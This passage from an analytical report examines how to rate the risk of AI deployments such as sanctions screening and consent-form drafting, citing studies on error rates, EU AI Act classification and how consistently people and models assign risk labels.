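The total of 83 depends on the mix of names, and Huyut deliberately included many difficult ones. A bank with few Turkish customers would miss fewer people this way. But a bank that tested its software only on exact names would conclude that it missed nobody. Loosening the match would find more listed people, but it would probably also produce more false alerts about customers with Arabic names.

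A much larger dataset has the same limitation. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other public sources, labelled by whether both records describe the same person, company or other entity. An automatic search had already discarded pairs with no searchable details in common. The dataset therefore tests how well a method judges possible matches, but not how many true matches the search missed.

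Smith and colleagues rank methods mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches found):

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
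| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |

Smith and colleagues report that the old matcher missed 0.6% of real matches, GPT-4o missed 0.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 8%. These figures seem to contradict their argument that going from 91% to 99% means materially fewer listed people being missed. The models were better at avoiding false matches. For example, the matcher gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list, although they had different fathers and different national identity numbers.

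These models are all old now, and a third of the pairs were automatic matches that raise every method's score. But the problem with the measure would remain with newer models, because F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, while a missed match and a false match harm different people in different ways.

### Money-laundering rules and the AI Act

Like tariff coding, sanctions screening at a private company matches none of the EU AI Act's listed uses. In the closest example from the European Commission's draft guidelines, an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering does not count as acting for law enforcement. The Act's law-enforcement entries also exclude administrative analysis by financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive reports of suspicious transactions.

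The Act's entry on personal credit scoring has an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. The Commission says this exception does not cover money-laundering checks, because other EU laws govern them and they are not about financial fraud. These checks normally fall outside the entry anyway, since they don't assess creditworthiness. However, a system for detecting money laundering or terrorist financing may be high-risk if it is functionally linked to credit scoring and intended for both purposes.

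If the Commission treats sanctions checks the same way, a European version of TransUnion's product might be high-risk when the alert and the credit score come from one linked system, but would not be if the company sold the name check separately. Ramirez could have been turned away from the dealership in either case.

A separate law fills part of this gap. Article 76(5) of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation will apply to most of the banks and other businesses it covers from 10 July 2027. It allows them to make decisions using AI on three conditions:

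- The system may process only data that the business obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
- "Meaningful human intervention" must ensure that certain decisions are accurate and appropriate. These include accepting or refusing a customer, ending the relationship, and making the checks on a customer stricter or looser.
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

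This supports the view that a use can have safeguards even if it isn't on the AI Act's list. But the right to challenge a decision helps only with false matches, because someone on a sanctions list whom the bank has wrongly accepted is unlikely to complain.

### Is clearing an alert a decision?

It is unclear whether clearing an alert counts as a decision under Article 76(5). A bank could argue that it decides only when an employee approves the account, and that clearing the alert is background work. But an employee who sees only "no match" has little chance of correcting a wrong clearance. Huyut points out that if clearing an alert does count, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also reduces human intervention in its decisions.

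The AI Act's exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks don't formally matter for an unlisted use, but their logic is still a useful test. Escalating an alert looks preparatory, since an investigator will make the decision. Clearing an alert does not, because the model has evaluated a particular case and nobody is due to review it afterwards. Clearing isn't narrowly procedural either, because deciding whether two spellings are versions of one name takes judgement.

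The model makes the decision itself when it clears an alert, but only prepares it for a human when it escalates one. A risk rating based on the escalated alerts would therefore be too low for the cleared ones.

Name matching is harder to classify. If a name raises no alert, the search result is final, at least until the next screening, even though name matching looks like an ordinary preparatory search. Banks screen customers repeatedly, but that helps only if something has changed. Starling, for example, repeated its search every 14 days with the same wrong setting.

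### The reviewer's place in the label

A rating by occupation would class sanctions screening as low risk, since the work normally needs no licence. A rating of the model would miss the mistakes at Apple and Starling, which seem to have been faults in software settings. It could also miss the 83 people in Huyut's experiment whom an ordinary name search failed to find. That search might not be an AI system under the EU's definition if it only applies fixed rules.

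Task labels are more useful if they separate searching, clearing and investigating, but the assessor then has to know where each result goes. Comparing names with a sanctions list seems clerical when an analyst reviews every possible match, but much less so when the result goes straight to a car dealer.

A system rating can take account of this, but it should not treat the reviewer as equally effective against both kinds of error. A reviewer who has dates of birth and addresses, and who acts before anyone refuses the customer, makes harm from a false match less likely and less severe, but does nothing about a missed match. At the medical-device importer, the compliance manager who hears only about probable matches would have no reason to question the others, so whoever assigns the label should assume that nobody checks them.

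Huyut recommends that people review a sample of the alerts a model clears. This is a good way to find a repeated mistake, such as misreading swapped dates, but a poor way to find individual people. Suppose a model clears 10,000 alerts and two of them concern listed people. If someone rechecks a random 5%, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 9.8\%.$$

It also misses names that never raised an alert. A company can cover both by adding invented customers based on listed people, as Huyut did, and counting how many get through the whole process undetected. If 100 of them had Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, Huyut's name search would miss about 31. Starling had no formal procedure for testing its screening. One invented customer, based on a listed person with no ties to the UK, could have exposed its mistake in 2017.

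## Consent forms: can good average quality hide a serious error?

The medical-device importer's assistant drafts consent-form text for trial patients. Like a sanctions reviewer, a patient reading the form cannot see what the software has left out. A draft can be clear, well organised and almost entirely correct, yet omit a fact that would have made the patient refuse.

### What a consent form has to do

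In treatment, a consent form records that a clinician explained a procedure, its risks and the reasonable alternatives, and that the patient agreed. In research, the form also has to explain that the purpose is to learn something and that taking part may not help the patient.

Section 46.116 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists what participants must learn before they join a study that it covers. (These are mainly studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has similar rules for device trials.) The list includes:

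- the purpose, procedures and expected length of the study, and which procedures are experimental
- reasonably foreseeable risks, expected benefits and alternative treatments
- how far the study will keep records confidential, and whether researchers may reuse data or samples
- whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, if the risk is more than minimal
- the right to refuse, or to leave at any time, without penalty

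A consent form must begin with a concise summary of the key information, in language the participant can understand. An ethics board normally has to approve the form before anyone signs it. Completeness and clarity can conflict, since a complete account of the risks is long and people struggle to understand long forms. AI editing is attractive because it might provide both.

Errors in consent forms are hard to notice. An omitted side effect may come to light only when someone experiences it, which is often too late to prevent the harm. A participant can leave a trial at any time, but leaving does not undo a drug reaction, and a surgical patient cannot withdraw consent after losing part of the liver.

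### Four jobs with one name

"AI for consent forms" can mean any of four jobs:

| Job | What the AI starts from | Example of a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A patient's record or a trial's protocol | Leaving out a risk |
| Simplifying | An approved form | Keeping a risk but dropping how severe it is |
| Translating | An approved form in another language | Reversing the meaning of an instruction |
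| Reading | A form that someone else wrote | Missing a limit on how a company may use the data |

Patients read the output of the first three. The fourth gives a company or researcher an answer, and the people it could harm may have signed their consent forms years earlier.

### Drafting: better scores, more invented facts

In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared consent texts written by physicians at a Beijing hospital with texts written by an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-pro. The physicians had written theirs for 70 patients starting targeted drugs for rheumatic diseases, and the model wrote a second text for each patient from data in the patient's record. Three rheumatologists scored all 140 texts on 13 items without knowing which ones the AI had written. The median score was 60 for the AI's texts and 50 for the physicians'.

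Two other physicians then checked every clinical statement against the patient's data, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Error | AI texts with at least one | Physicians' texts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Hallucination | 27.1% | 0% |
| Omission | 8.6% | 20.0% |

Only the difference in hallucinations was statistically significant. These were mostly plausible inferences that the AI stated as facts about the patient without support in the record. For example, if the record said that a patient had stopped taking a drug, the AI might write that the drug had failed. The 27.1% therefore doesn't mean that the AI made up side effects in a quarter of its texts. Xie and colleagues sorted errors by type rather than by potential harm, so the rate doesn't show how many hallucinations could have affected a patient's choice.

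The overall scores barely reflected these errors. Of the AI's 9.95-point lead, 9.38 points came from fuller coverage of benefits, risks and alternatives. Faithfulness to the record was a single item, on which the AI trailed by only 0.11 points. The three rheumatologists had the patient's data when they scored the texts, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the small gap. The physicians may also have lost points on this item for their own omissions, which would have narrowed it. Specialists can apparently read a text alongside the record and give it a good score without penalising it much for an invented fact.

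The physicians' texts were a modest standard for comparison. Their median score for covering alternatives was 1, compared with 5 for the AI's texts, although Chinese rules require that patients learn about reasonable alternatives. The physicians may have covered these in conversation. Their texts also omitted information more often, typically about a patient's own risk factors, though the sample was too small to show whether this difference was real. Such omissions could matter more than the AI's invented details, because a patient is more likely to notice a false statement about their own history than a missing risk.

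There is less evidence on drafting consent forms for research. Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, had an AI model write the opening summary of the consent forms for four studies. Eight evaluators, two per study, scored each part as complete (3), incomplete (2), absent (1) or incorrect (0). The AI's risk sections averaged 2.63, compared with 2.38 for the human-written ones.

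An average of 2.63 over eight ratings could come from five "complete" and three "incomplete", or from seven "complete" and one "incorrect", which would be much more worrying. The standard deviation that Shi and colleagues report fits the first pattern, but someone who saw only the average could not tell which pattern produced it.

### Simplifying: the risk stays, the severity goes

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite the liver-surgery consent forms of seven South Korean hospitals for a first-year middle-school student while keeping all essential information. The new forms were about 30% shorter, the average sentence length fell from 15 words to 9, and both readability measures improved.

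Liver surgeons then rated the originals and the rewrites. The average rating for the description of risks fell from 2.29 for the originals to 1.92 for the rewrites. The fall was not quite statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison, but it was significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals and raters. At one hospital the rating fell from 2.85 to 1.80, while at another it rose from 1.85 to 2.15.

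Oh and colleagues examined the form whose risk rating fell most and found that ChatGPT-4o had generally kept the list of complications but had often removed details of their severity, consequences and treatment, including for liver failure. A checklist that asks whether the form mentions liver failure would pass both "liver failure can occur" and "liver failure can occur and may be fatal". The surgeons may also have rated the rewrites lower because they dislike plain prose. They reported no outright omissions but found the rewrites oversimplified and less professional, and they probably guessed which versions were simplified, despite the blinding.

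ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might keep more of the detail. But the instruction is also part of the problem, because "all essential information" doesn't specify which information is essential.

### Translating: the language matters

*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) compared two Bengali translations of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer, one by Google Translate and one by a professional. An independent assessment found 11 errors in the Google Translate version that completely changed the meaning or made text unusable, and one in the professional version. Google Translate turned a statement that the medicine would help to kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction to the patient to kill them.

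Error rates vary enormously between languages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports the share of sections containing an error that could affect a patient's care:

| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

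A hospital that tested its software only in Spanish would conclude that AI was as good as a professional. A task label such as "translate patient information" can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't name the language.

A US rule avoids the problem by basing its requirements on the text being translated. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires the health-care organisations it covers to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights or benefits, accuracy is essential, or the language is complex or technical. A consent form for surgery probably meets all three conditions. The rule makes no exception for software with a good record, which is sensible for a language like Somali, though cautious for Spanish.

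### Reading forms for permission to reuse data

Drug companies often want to use trial data for new research, but first have to find out what participants agreed to. Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, built a tool for this at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. It finds relevant passages in a consent form and uses GPT-4.1 to answer 21 questions, such as whether outside researchers may use the data. The forms were unsigned templates, so the study did not test whether the tool could read choices that individual participants had marked.

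The tool took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a person. After three rounds of changes to its instructions, it answered 92.1% of the questions correctly on a final set of 104 forms. Across all 488 forms in the validation, including the earlier rounds, it averaged 89.6%. But it got all 21 answers right for only 186 forms, or 38%.

If errors had been independent, the share of completely correct forms would have been much lower:

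$$0.896^{21} \approx 10\%.$$

The errors were concentrated in some countries' forms. For example, the tool got everything right on 32 of 39 Polish forms but only 6 of 51 South Korean ones.

The tool did worst at identifying whether a form contains any other restriction on reuse, which is probably the question that matters most to participants. It recognised such a restriction in 10 of the 108 forms that had one. Its accuracy on this question was still 71%, because most forms had no such restriction. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 78% without finding any restrictions. The tool's accuracy had improved to 84% by the final round, but Amugongo and colleagues don't report separately how many restrictions it found in that round.

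Nearly half of the tool's errors were on questions the form did not address, where the tool inferred permission or refusal from other wording. Xie and colleagues' model similarly filled gaps in patients' records.

An omitted side effect can lead to physical injury, but a missed restriction doesn't. A company that discovers the mistake can stop using the data, though it can't easily withdraw results it has already published or shared. But a template applies to everyone who signed it, so one wrong answer could affect hundreds of people, few of whom would find out.

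### Do patients understand the result?

In the drafting and simplification studies, experts judged the documents. No patient saw Xie and colleagues' AI texts, and Oh and colleagues did not test whether patients understood the simpler forms. None of this work measured whether anyone would have made a different decision.

Hibbs and colleagues asked 121 Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking volunteers what they had learned from the translated booklet. Only 16% understood that the treatment aimed to prolong life and improve its quality but would not cure the disease, and the professional translation did no better than the faulty one. So a comprehension test can also fail to reveal serious errors if few readers understand either version. In a later simulated consultation with a doctor and an interpreter, 60% of those with a professionally translated bilingual consent form understood the aim of treatment,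 compared with 35% of those with an English-only form.

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, including a few randomised trials. In one trial, patients who could question a chatbot about a heart procedure understood the procedure's risks better than those who had only the usual talk with a physician. In another, on vasectomy, the reported improvement was in how well the clinicians thought their patients understood. These trials are encouraging for chatbots that answer patients' questions, which are different tools from those that write consent forms.

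### Is a consent tool a medical device?

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't seem to cover consent tools for treatment or research. Such a tool could still be high-risk through the Act's product-safety route if it is a medical device.

EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide to the official guidance, explains that whether software qualifies depends almost entirely on what the maker claims it does, not on how it works.

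Software that reads forms for data permissions has no medical purpose. A tool that simplifies or translates a standard leaflet probably has none either, but one that estimates a patient's own chance of a complication probably has one. The kind of drafting in Xie and colleagues' paper falls in between, because the texts covered reasons for and against giving a particular patient the drug. A vendor that calls this documentation software can fairly argue that it isn't a medical device. That argument is much weaker if the vendor advertises that the software spots reasons not to treat, even though patients would read the same text.

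If the tool is a medical device, its class depends on how significant its information is and on the patient's condition, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The international grid for classifying medical software is similar. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside check, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act.

The Act's exemption for improving finished human work covers only listed uses, so it doesn't formally apply here, but it is still a useful test of simplification. Oh and colleagues told the model to keep all essential information, so its intended task was only to improve the wording, but its output changed what patients would learn about liver failure. The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly, which favours judging the simplification by its result. Simplification should count as improvement only if someone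 has compared the risks described in both versions.

### What a physician's signature adds

A signature makes a named person responsible for the text, but it doesn't show that they compared it with anything. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* that it is not enough to state generally that a human is "in the loop".

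Xie and colleagues recommend that the treating physician verify each item, and that the draft read "information not provided" where the record lacks the information. They did not test how well this works or how long it takes. The treating physician has met the patient, and so might do better than the study's three raters.

A reviewer also needs separate checks for invented facts and omissions. To catch invented facts, the reviewer has to look in the record for support for each statement in the draft. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to look in the draft for each item from the record, or from a list of the drug's known risks. Someone who does only the first check can approve a text in which every sentence is true but a serious side effect is missing.

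An ethics board normally gives research consent forms a second check by reviewing the template. This helps, but any error the board misses reaches every participant. A consent text that AI writes for one patient's treatment can mislead only that patient, but perhaps only one busy physician will check it.

### Which label fits?

Task labels separate the four jobs, but "simplify a document" and "extract information from a form" sound clerical. Role labels depend on local rules. The Beijing hospital allows only attending or more senior physicians with at least five years' experience to write these texts, while the importer's office staff need no licence to draft similar ones. A model rating would be the same whether DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote consent texts or appointment letters.

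Koliou and colleagues propose a scheme that rates what the whole tool does, and their five levels set safeguards according to its most influential function:

| Level | Function |
|---|---|
| 1 | Editing behind the scenes |
| 2 | Fixed general information for patients |
| 3 | Answering patients' questions |
| 4 | Predicting an individual patient's outcome |
| 5 | Ranking or recommending treatments |

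Review by a clinician does not lower the level, which is sensible given how little is known about how well such review works. The scheme could also help a hospital notice when a vendor's update turns a leaflet into a chatbot. But texts like Xie and colleagues' are hard to classify because they are fixed documents that contain claims about one patient.

The levels also depend little on what the patient is agreeing to. Fixed text for a blood test and for liver surgery would both be Level 2, though an omission from the surgery text could be fatal. The importer should therefore base its label on the most serious harm each trial could cause. Text for a trial that only asks patients to fill in a questionnaire could get a fairly low label, but text for a trial that implants a new device should get a high one, however well the assistant's drafts score on average.

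## How consistently people and AI models apply the schemes

Two hospital managers could apply Koliou and colleagues' levels carefully and still label the same consent text differently. If this happens often, similar patients get different protection depending on who classified the text.

Researchers can measure accuracy, by comparing labels with a correct answer, or agreement, by comparing assessors with each other. Raw agreement can mislead. If two assessors each labelled 90% of systems "low-risk" at random, they would still agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

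$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values above 0.8 are satisfactory, and values below 0.67 are too low to support even tentative conclusions.

### What practitioners find difficult

In *Self-Service or Not*, a 2025 conference paper, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner turned the AI Act's rules into an online questionnaire and had 78 employees of one very large company use it to classify AI systems. The research team watched 11 of the employees, and the other 67 worked alone.

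Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether an EU product law covers the system and requires an outside check. Answering it can take detailed knowledge of any of 20 laws. Of the 11 people the team observed, those with broad or unfinished systems often struggled to classify them confidently. A general-purpose office assistant like the medical-device importer's would probably be hard to classify too.

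The study measured participants' difficulty and confidence, not whether their answers were correct, so someone who confidently misunderstood a question would not be counted among the 21. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law and might apply that definition without noticing that the AI Act's is different. Several of the observed participants also answered the questions about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, when they should have considered its intended use.

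Definitions and examples were the most popular help features. Participants rated access to an expert highly, but only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details. A company that relies on staff to ask for help may therefore hear from few of them.

### A test with correct answers

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels people assigned. Sixteen people who worked in AI-related fields sorted eight short descriptions of AI systems into the draft Act's four risk levels. Seven had a legal background and nine a technical one, according to the team's earlier report, *Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues). Each person classified four cases using only the draft's rules and the other four with a decision tree.

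Four of the cases, such as a spam filter, were "obvious" because the draft covered them. The other four came from published discussions of difficult cases. One of these was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to keep going.

On the obvious cases, people gave 21 correct answers out of 32 (65.6%) without the tree and 23 out of 32 (71.9%) with it. Hanif and colleagues call the tree practically useful, which seems too strong a claim for a difference of two answers in such a small sample. More importantly, people who worked with AI got about a third of the obvious cases wrong.

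Agreement was low too:

| Participants | Obvious cases: alpha without tree | With tree | Difficult cases: alpha without tree | With tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Technical background | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The tree seemed to help the technical participants with obvious cases, but agreement on the difficult cases fell in both groups. With so few people, these changes could easily be due to chance, but every agreement value is far below 0.67.

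The tree's design may be partly responsible. Its first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values, and participants often disagreed about the answer. One of the supposedly obvious cases was software for recognising patients' emotions. Nearly half of the participants thought it would not significantly breach anyone's rights, so they rated it limited-risk. Others saw a possible breach and rated it high-risk.

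Assessors should disagree less when they match a system's purpose to a list than when they answer an open question about harm. The final Act relies mainly on such matching, so assessors might apply it more consistently than this tree.

### How many systems are unclear?

appliedAI (2023), in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, applied the draft Act to 106 business uses of AI. It labelled 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not settle the other 42. Depending on how those 42 turned out, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

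Clarity varied greatly by department. Nine of ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of ten in accounting and finance were unclear, partly because it was uncertain whether legally required money-laundering checks count as work for a public authority. The 40% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the review predates the exemptions in Article 6(3), the European Commission's draft guidelines have since addressed the question about money-laundering checks, and legislators have rewritten the unclear definition of a safety component.

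*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a more recent study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of their products. An AI model classified each use from public descriptions, and legal experts then reviewed the results. The institute could not reach a conclusion for 69 start-ups (11%) and rated 25.4% of the rest high-risk.

The fall from 40% to 11% is encouraging, but the two studies classified different things under different versions of the law. The remaining doubts also seem to come from missing facts, which better legal guidance cannot supply. The institute says it lacked information about some products or about how customers would deploy them.

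The institute also concludes that the Commission's 2021 estimate, that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, does not apply to German start-ups. This doesn't follow, because the study gave each start-up the label of its riskiest use. Suppose every start-up had four uses, and 7% of all uses were high-risk, independently of one another. The share of start-ups with at least one high-risk use would be

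$$1 - 0.93^4 \approx 25\%.$$

That matches the institute's result, even though 7% is well within the Commission's range. A start-up's uses probably resemble each other, so the true share of high-risk uses is likely higher than 7%, but it can't be calculated from the 25.4% alone.

The assessor's profession can affect a system's risk classification as much as the wording of the law does. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), computer scientists and a legal scholar classified systems together under the draft Act. The computer scientists recognised some high-risk cases that the legal scholar missed, and vice versa. Two lawyers could therefore agree on a classification and both miss something technical.

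### AI models as classifiers

In an early test of AI classification, *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), an AI model's risk labels for 138 uses of mobile and wearable technology matched those of two researchers 85% of the time. The researchers had rated 58% of the uses high-risk and nearly all the rest low-risk. Random labels in those proportions would match about 51% of the time, so the agreement beyond chance was roughly 0.7 on a scale like alpha's, which is respectable but short of satisfactory.

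*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairly small model, Mistral Small 3.2, on 339 invented systems. The model could look up relevant articles of the Act.

| Correct label | Number of systems | Share the model labelled correctly | Share of the model's labels of this kind that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
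| Limited-risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model classified about 71% of the systems correctly. Most of its mistakes were labels that were too high, which it gave to about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems. The Act defines minimal risk only as whatever the other categories don't cover, so a model has little text to match.

These scores may overstate the model's ability. Another AI model wrote each description to fit a particular category, and Davvetas and colleagues used that category as the correct answer. Real companies write product descriptions to attract customers, so theirs may fit the categories less clearly. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the descriptions in their dataset are ambiguous and that legal experts still need to validate it.

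Newer models know the Act well. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about it to eight AI assistants. GPT-5.5 with a basic search tool for retrieving relevant text answered 89% of them fully correctly, while the weakest assistant managed 63%. Only two of the five products built for regulatory work achieved a better overall score than all three general-purpose baselines. (That score also counted speed and brevity.)

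The assistants most often failed the question of whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no", and they failed in 45 of 48 judgements, typically for saying "not necessarily". That answer is arguably better, because such a system is still high-risk if it profiles people. An assistant that learned to say "no" would score higher but might give a company worse advice. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the high failure rate may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

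Legal experts can disagree substantially even after the risk class is settled. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six people with legal training judged whether 120 fictional high-risk systems complied with particular articles of the Act. Each system received scores from three of them, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651. One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s.

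Much of the disagreement came from two assessors, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. This is encouraging because training can correct a consistent bias more easily than random error.

The best AI model in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score for all but seven systems. This doesn't show that the model was better than an individual expert, because a median smooths out individual experts' quirks. Companies might prefer a lenient model such as o3 mini, which scored 54.2% of the systems as more compliant than the experts' median and only 1.7% as less compliant.

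### The same jobs, rated by different models

AI models have also rated entire labour markets, and the results depend heavily on the model. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the standard exposure test to US jobs, giving each model the same task descriptions and scoring instructions. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the models were GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

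Accounts of the study give conflicting versions of the main result:

- Northwestern University says that AI could affect between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks, depending on the model, and that between 3% and 51% of occupations are at high risk.
- IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), which Yin wrote, describes the range of 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high exposure.
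- Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* similarly gives the share of jobs at risk as between less than 15% and 50%.

Northwestern's version is probably right. Yin and colleagues report a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure, which matches 51% divided by 14%, whereas 51% divided by 3% is 17. The narrower range is therefore most likely the average exposure of a job, and the wider one the share of occupations above a high-risk threshold.

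A threshold can magnify the difference between two sets of ratings, as with the automation estimates of 2013 and 2016. For example, if "high-risk" means more than 50% exposed, a model that rates every occupation as 45% exposed classifies none as high-risk, while a model that rates every occupation as 55% exposed classifies them all as high-risk.

A regulator who asked an AI model to rate the consequences of errors could run into the same problem, although exposure is different from harm. If those ratings varied as much as these exposure labels did, switching models could change the class of nearly half of all occupations, even if the jobs and scoring instructions stayed the same.

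Gao and Huang's AI-generated capability scores, by contrast, closely matched experts' rankings. They used a different scale and averaged four models' scores, which may explain the difference. Averaging is a sensible precaution because it cancels out some of each model's peculiarities, but it can't remove a mistake that all the models share.

Records of how people use AI don't give a stable measure either. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that the estimated effect on employment changed by a factor of 1.9 when they used data from a different AI platform. Data from one vendor's consumer and business services even gave estimates in opposite directions, because different kinds of workers use each.

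### Facts and judgements

Assessors seem to agree more when establishing a fact than when judging how much something matters. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) found a similar pattern when four people sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI.

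Every unit of classification involves some of each:

| Unit | Usually easy to establish | Likely source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use | Whether a product built for one purpose matches an entry | What a general-purpose product is for, and whether an exemption applies |
| Role | Whether the law requires a licence | Where general information ends and professional practice begins |
| Task | Whether the work fits a description | How much harm an error could do |
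| Model | Whether training compute exceeds a threshold | Whether the tests have revealed what the model can do |
| System | Which accounts and tools the software can use | Where the system ends, and how many errors its reviewers catch |

The studies of people applying the AI Act provide evidence on the first row, and the exposure ratings provide indirect evidence on the third. The other rows are based on the rules, not on experiments in which several assessors labelled the same deployments. Two officials could also disagree when applying the US federal "principal basis" test.

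By this reasoning, whole systems should be the hardest unit to rate consistently. Gasiola and colleagues point out that EU institutions had presented no specific method for calculating risk, from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. But a questionnaire can replace some judgements with questions of fact. Two assessors may well disagree on "Could an error cause serious harm?", but they should give the same answer to "Can the assistant send a consent text to a patient before a doctor has compared it with the clinical report?"

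A better unit of classification can lose its advantage if assessors apply it inconsistently. Suppose 20 of 100 deployments have high stakes. If everyone correctly applies a crude list that covers 15 of them, they will identify those 15. Experts using a system rating might identify all 20, but ordinary assessors who miss three in ten would identify only 14. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a rule that labelled every deployment "low-risk" would produce perfect agreement and identify none of the 20.

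Disagreement among honest assessors also helps dishonest companies. Suppose 70% of competent assessors would label a borderline system "high-risk". If a company consults three of them independently, the chance that at least one gives it a lower label is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

A company can get several assessments of a deployment's risk, keep the one it prefers and discard the others. With AI models, this would take minutes and cost almost nothing. Regulators could make it harder by requiring companies to keep every assessment they obtain, including those from AI models, and by having a second assessor relabel a random sample of deployments without seeing the first label.

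## What misclassification costs under each scheme

Relabelling deployments costs money, and so do the safeguards that come with a high label. To judge whether either is worth paying for, a regulator has to compare the harm from labels that are too low with the waste from labels that are too high.

### Putting both errors on one scale

Suppose the safeguards for a high-risk deployment cost $S$ a year and would prevent harm worth $H$ a year if the stakes really are high. Safeguards rarely prevent all the harm, so $H$ covers only the part they stop. For example, suppose the medical-device importer's assistant has a 40% chance each year of producing a defective consent text that does €1 million of harm, and proper review would catch three such texts in four. Then

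$$H = 0.4 \times 0.75 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 300{,}000 \text{ euros}.$$

A needless high label wastes $S$. A low label on a high-stakes deployment allows harm of $H$, but the company does save $S$ by not buying the safeguards, so the net loss is $H - S$. Across many deployments, the average cost of wrong labels is

$$C = m(H - S) + fS,$$

where $m$ is the share of all deployments that have high stakes but a low label, and $f$ is the share that have low stakes but a high label. If $S$ is €30,000, $m$ is 2% and $f$ is 10%, wrong labels cost an average of €8,400 per deployment. Over-classification is five times as common as under-classification in this example, but it accounts for only about a third of the cost.

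Often nobody knows whether the stakes are high. If the probability is $p$, safeguards cost $S$ either way, while going without them costs $pH$ on average. Safeguards are therefore worth buying when

$$p > \frac{S}{H}.$$

For the consent text, the break-even probability is €30,000 divided by €300,000, or 10%. The importer should pay for the review even if it thinks there is only a 15% chance that the trial is dangerous enough for an omission to matter. For meeting summaries, where better review might prevent €1,000 of wasted time a year, no probability would justify spending €30,000.

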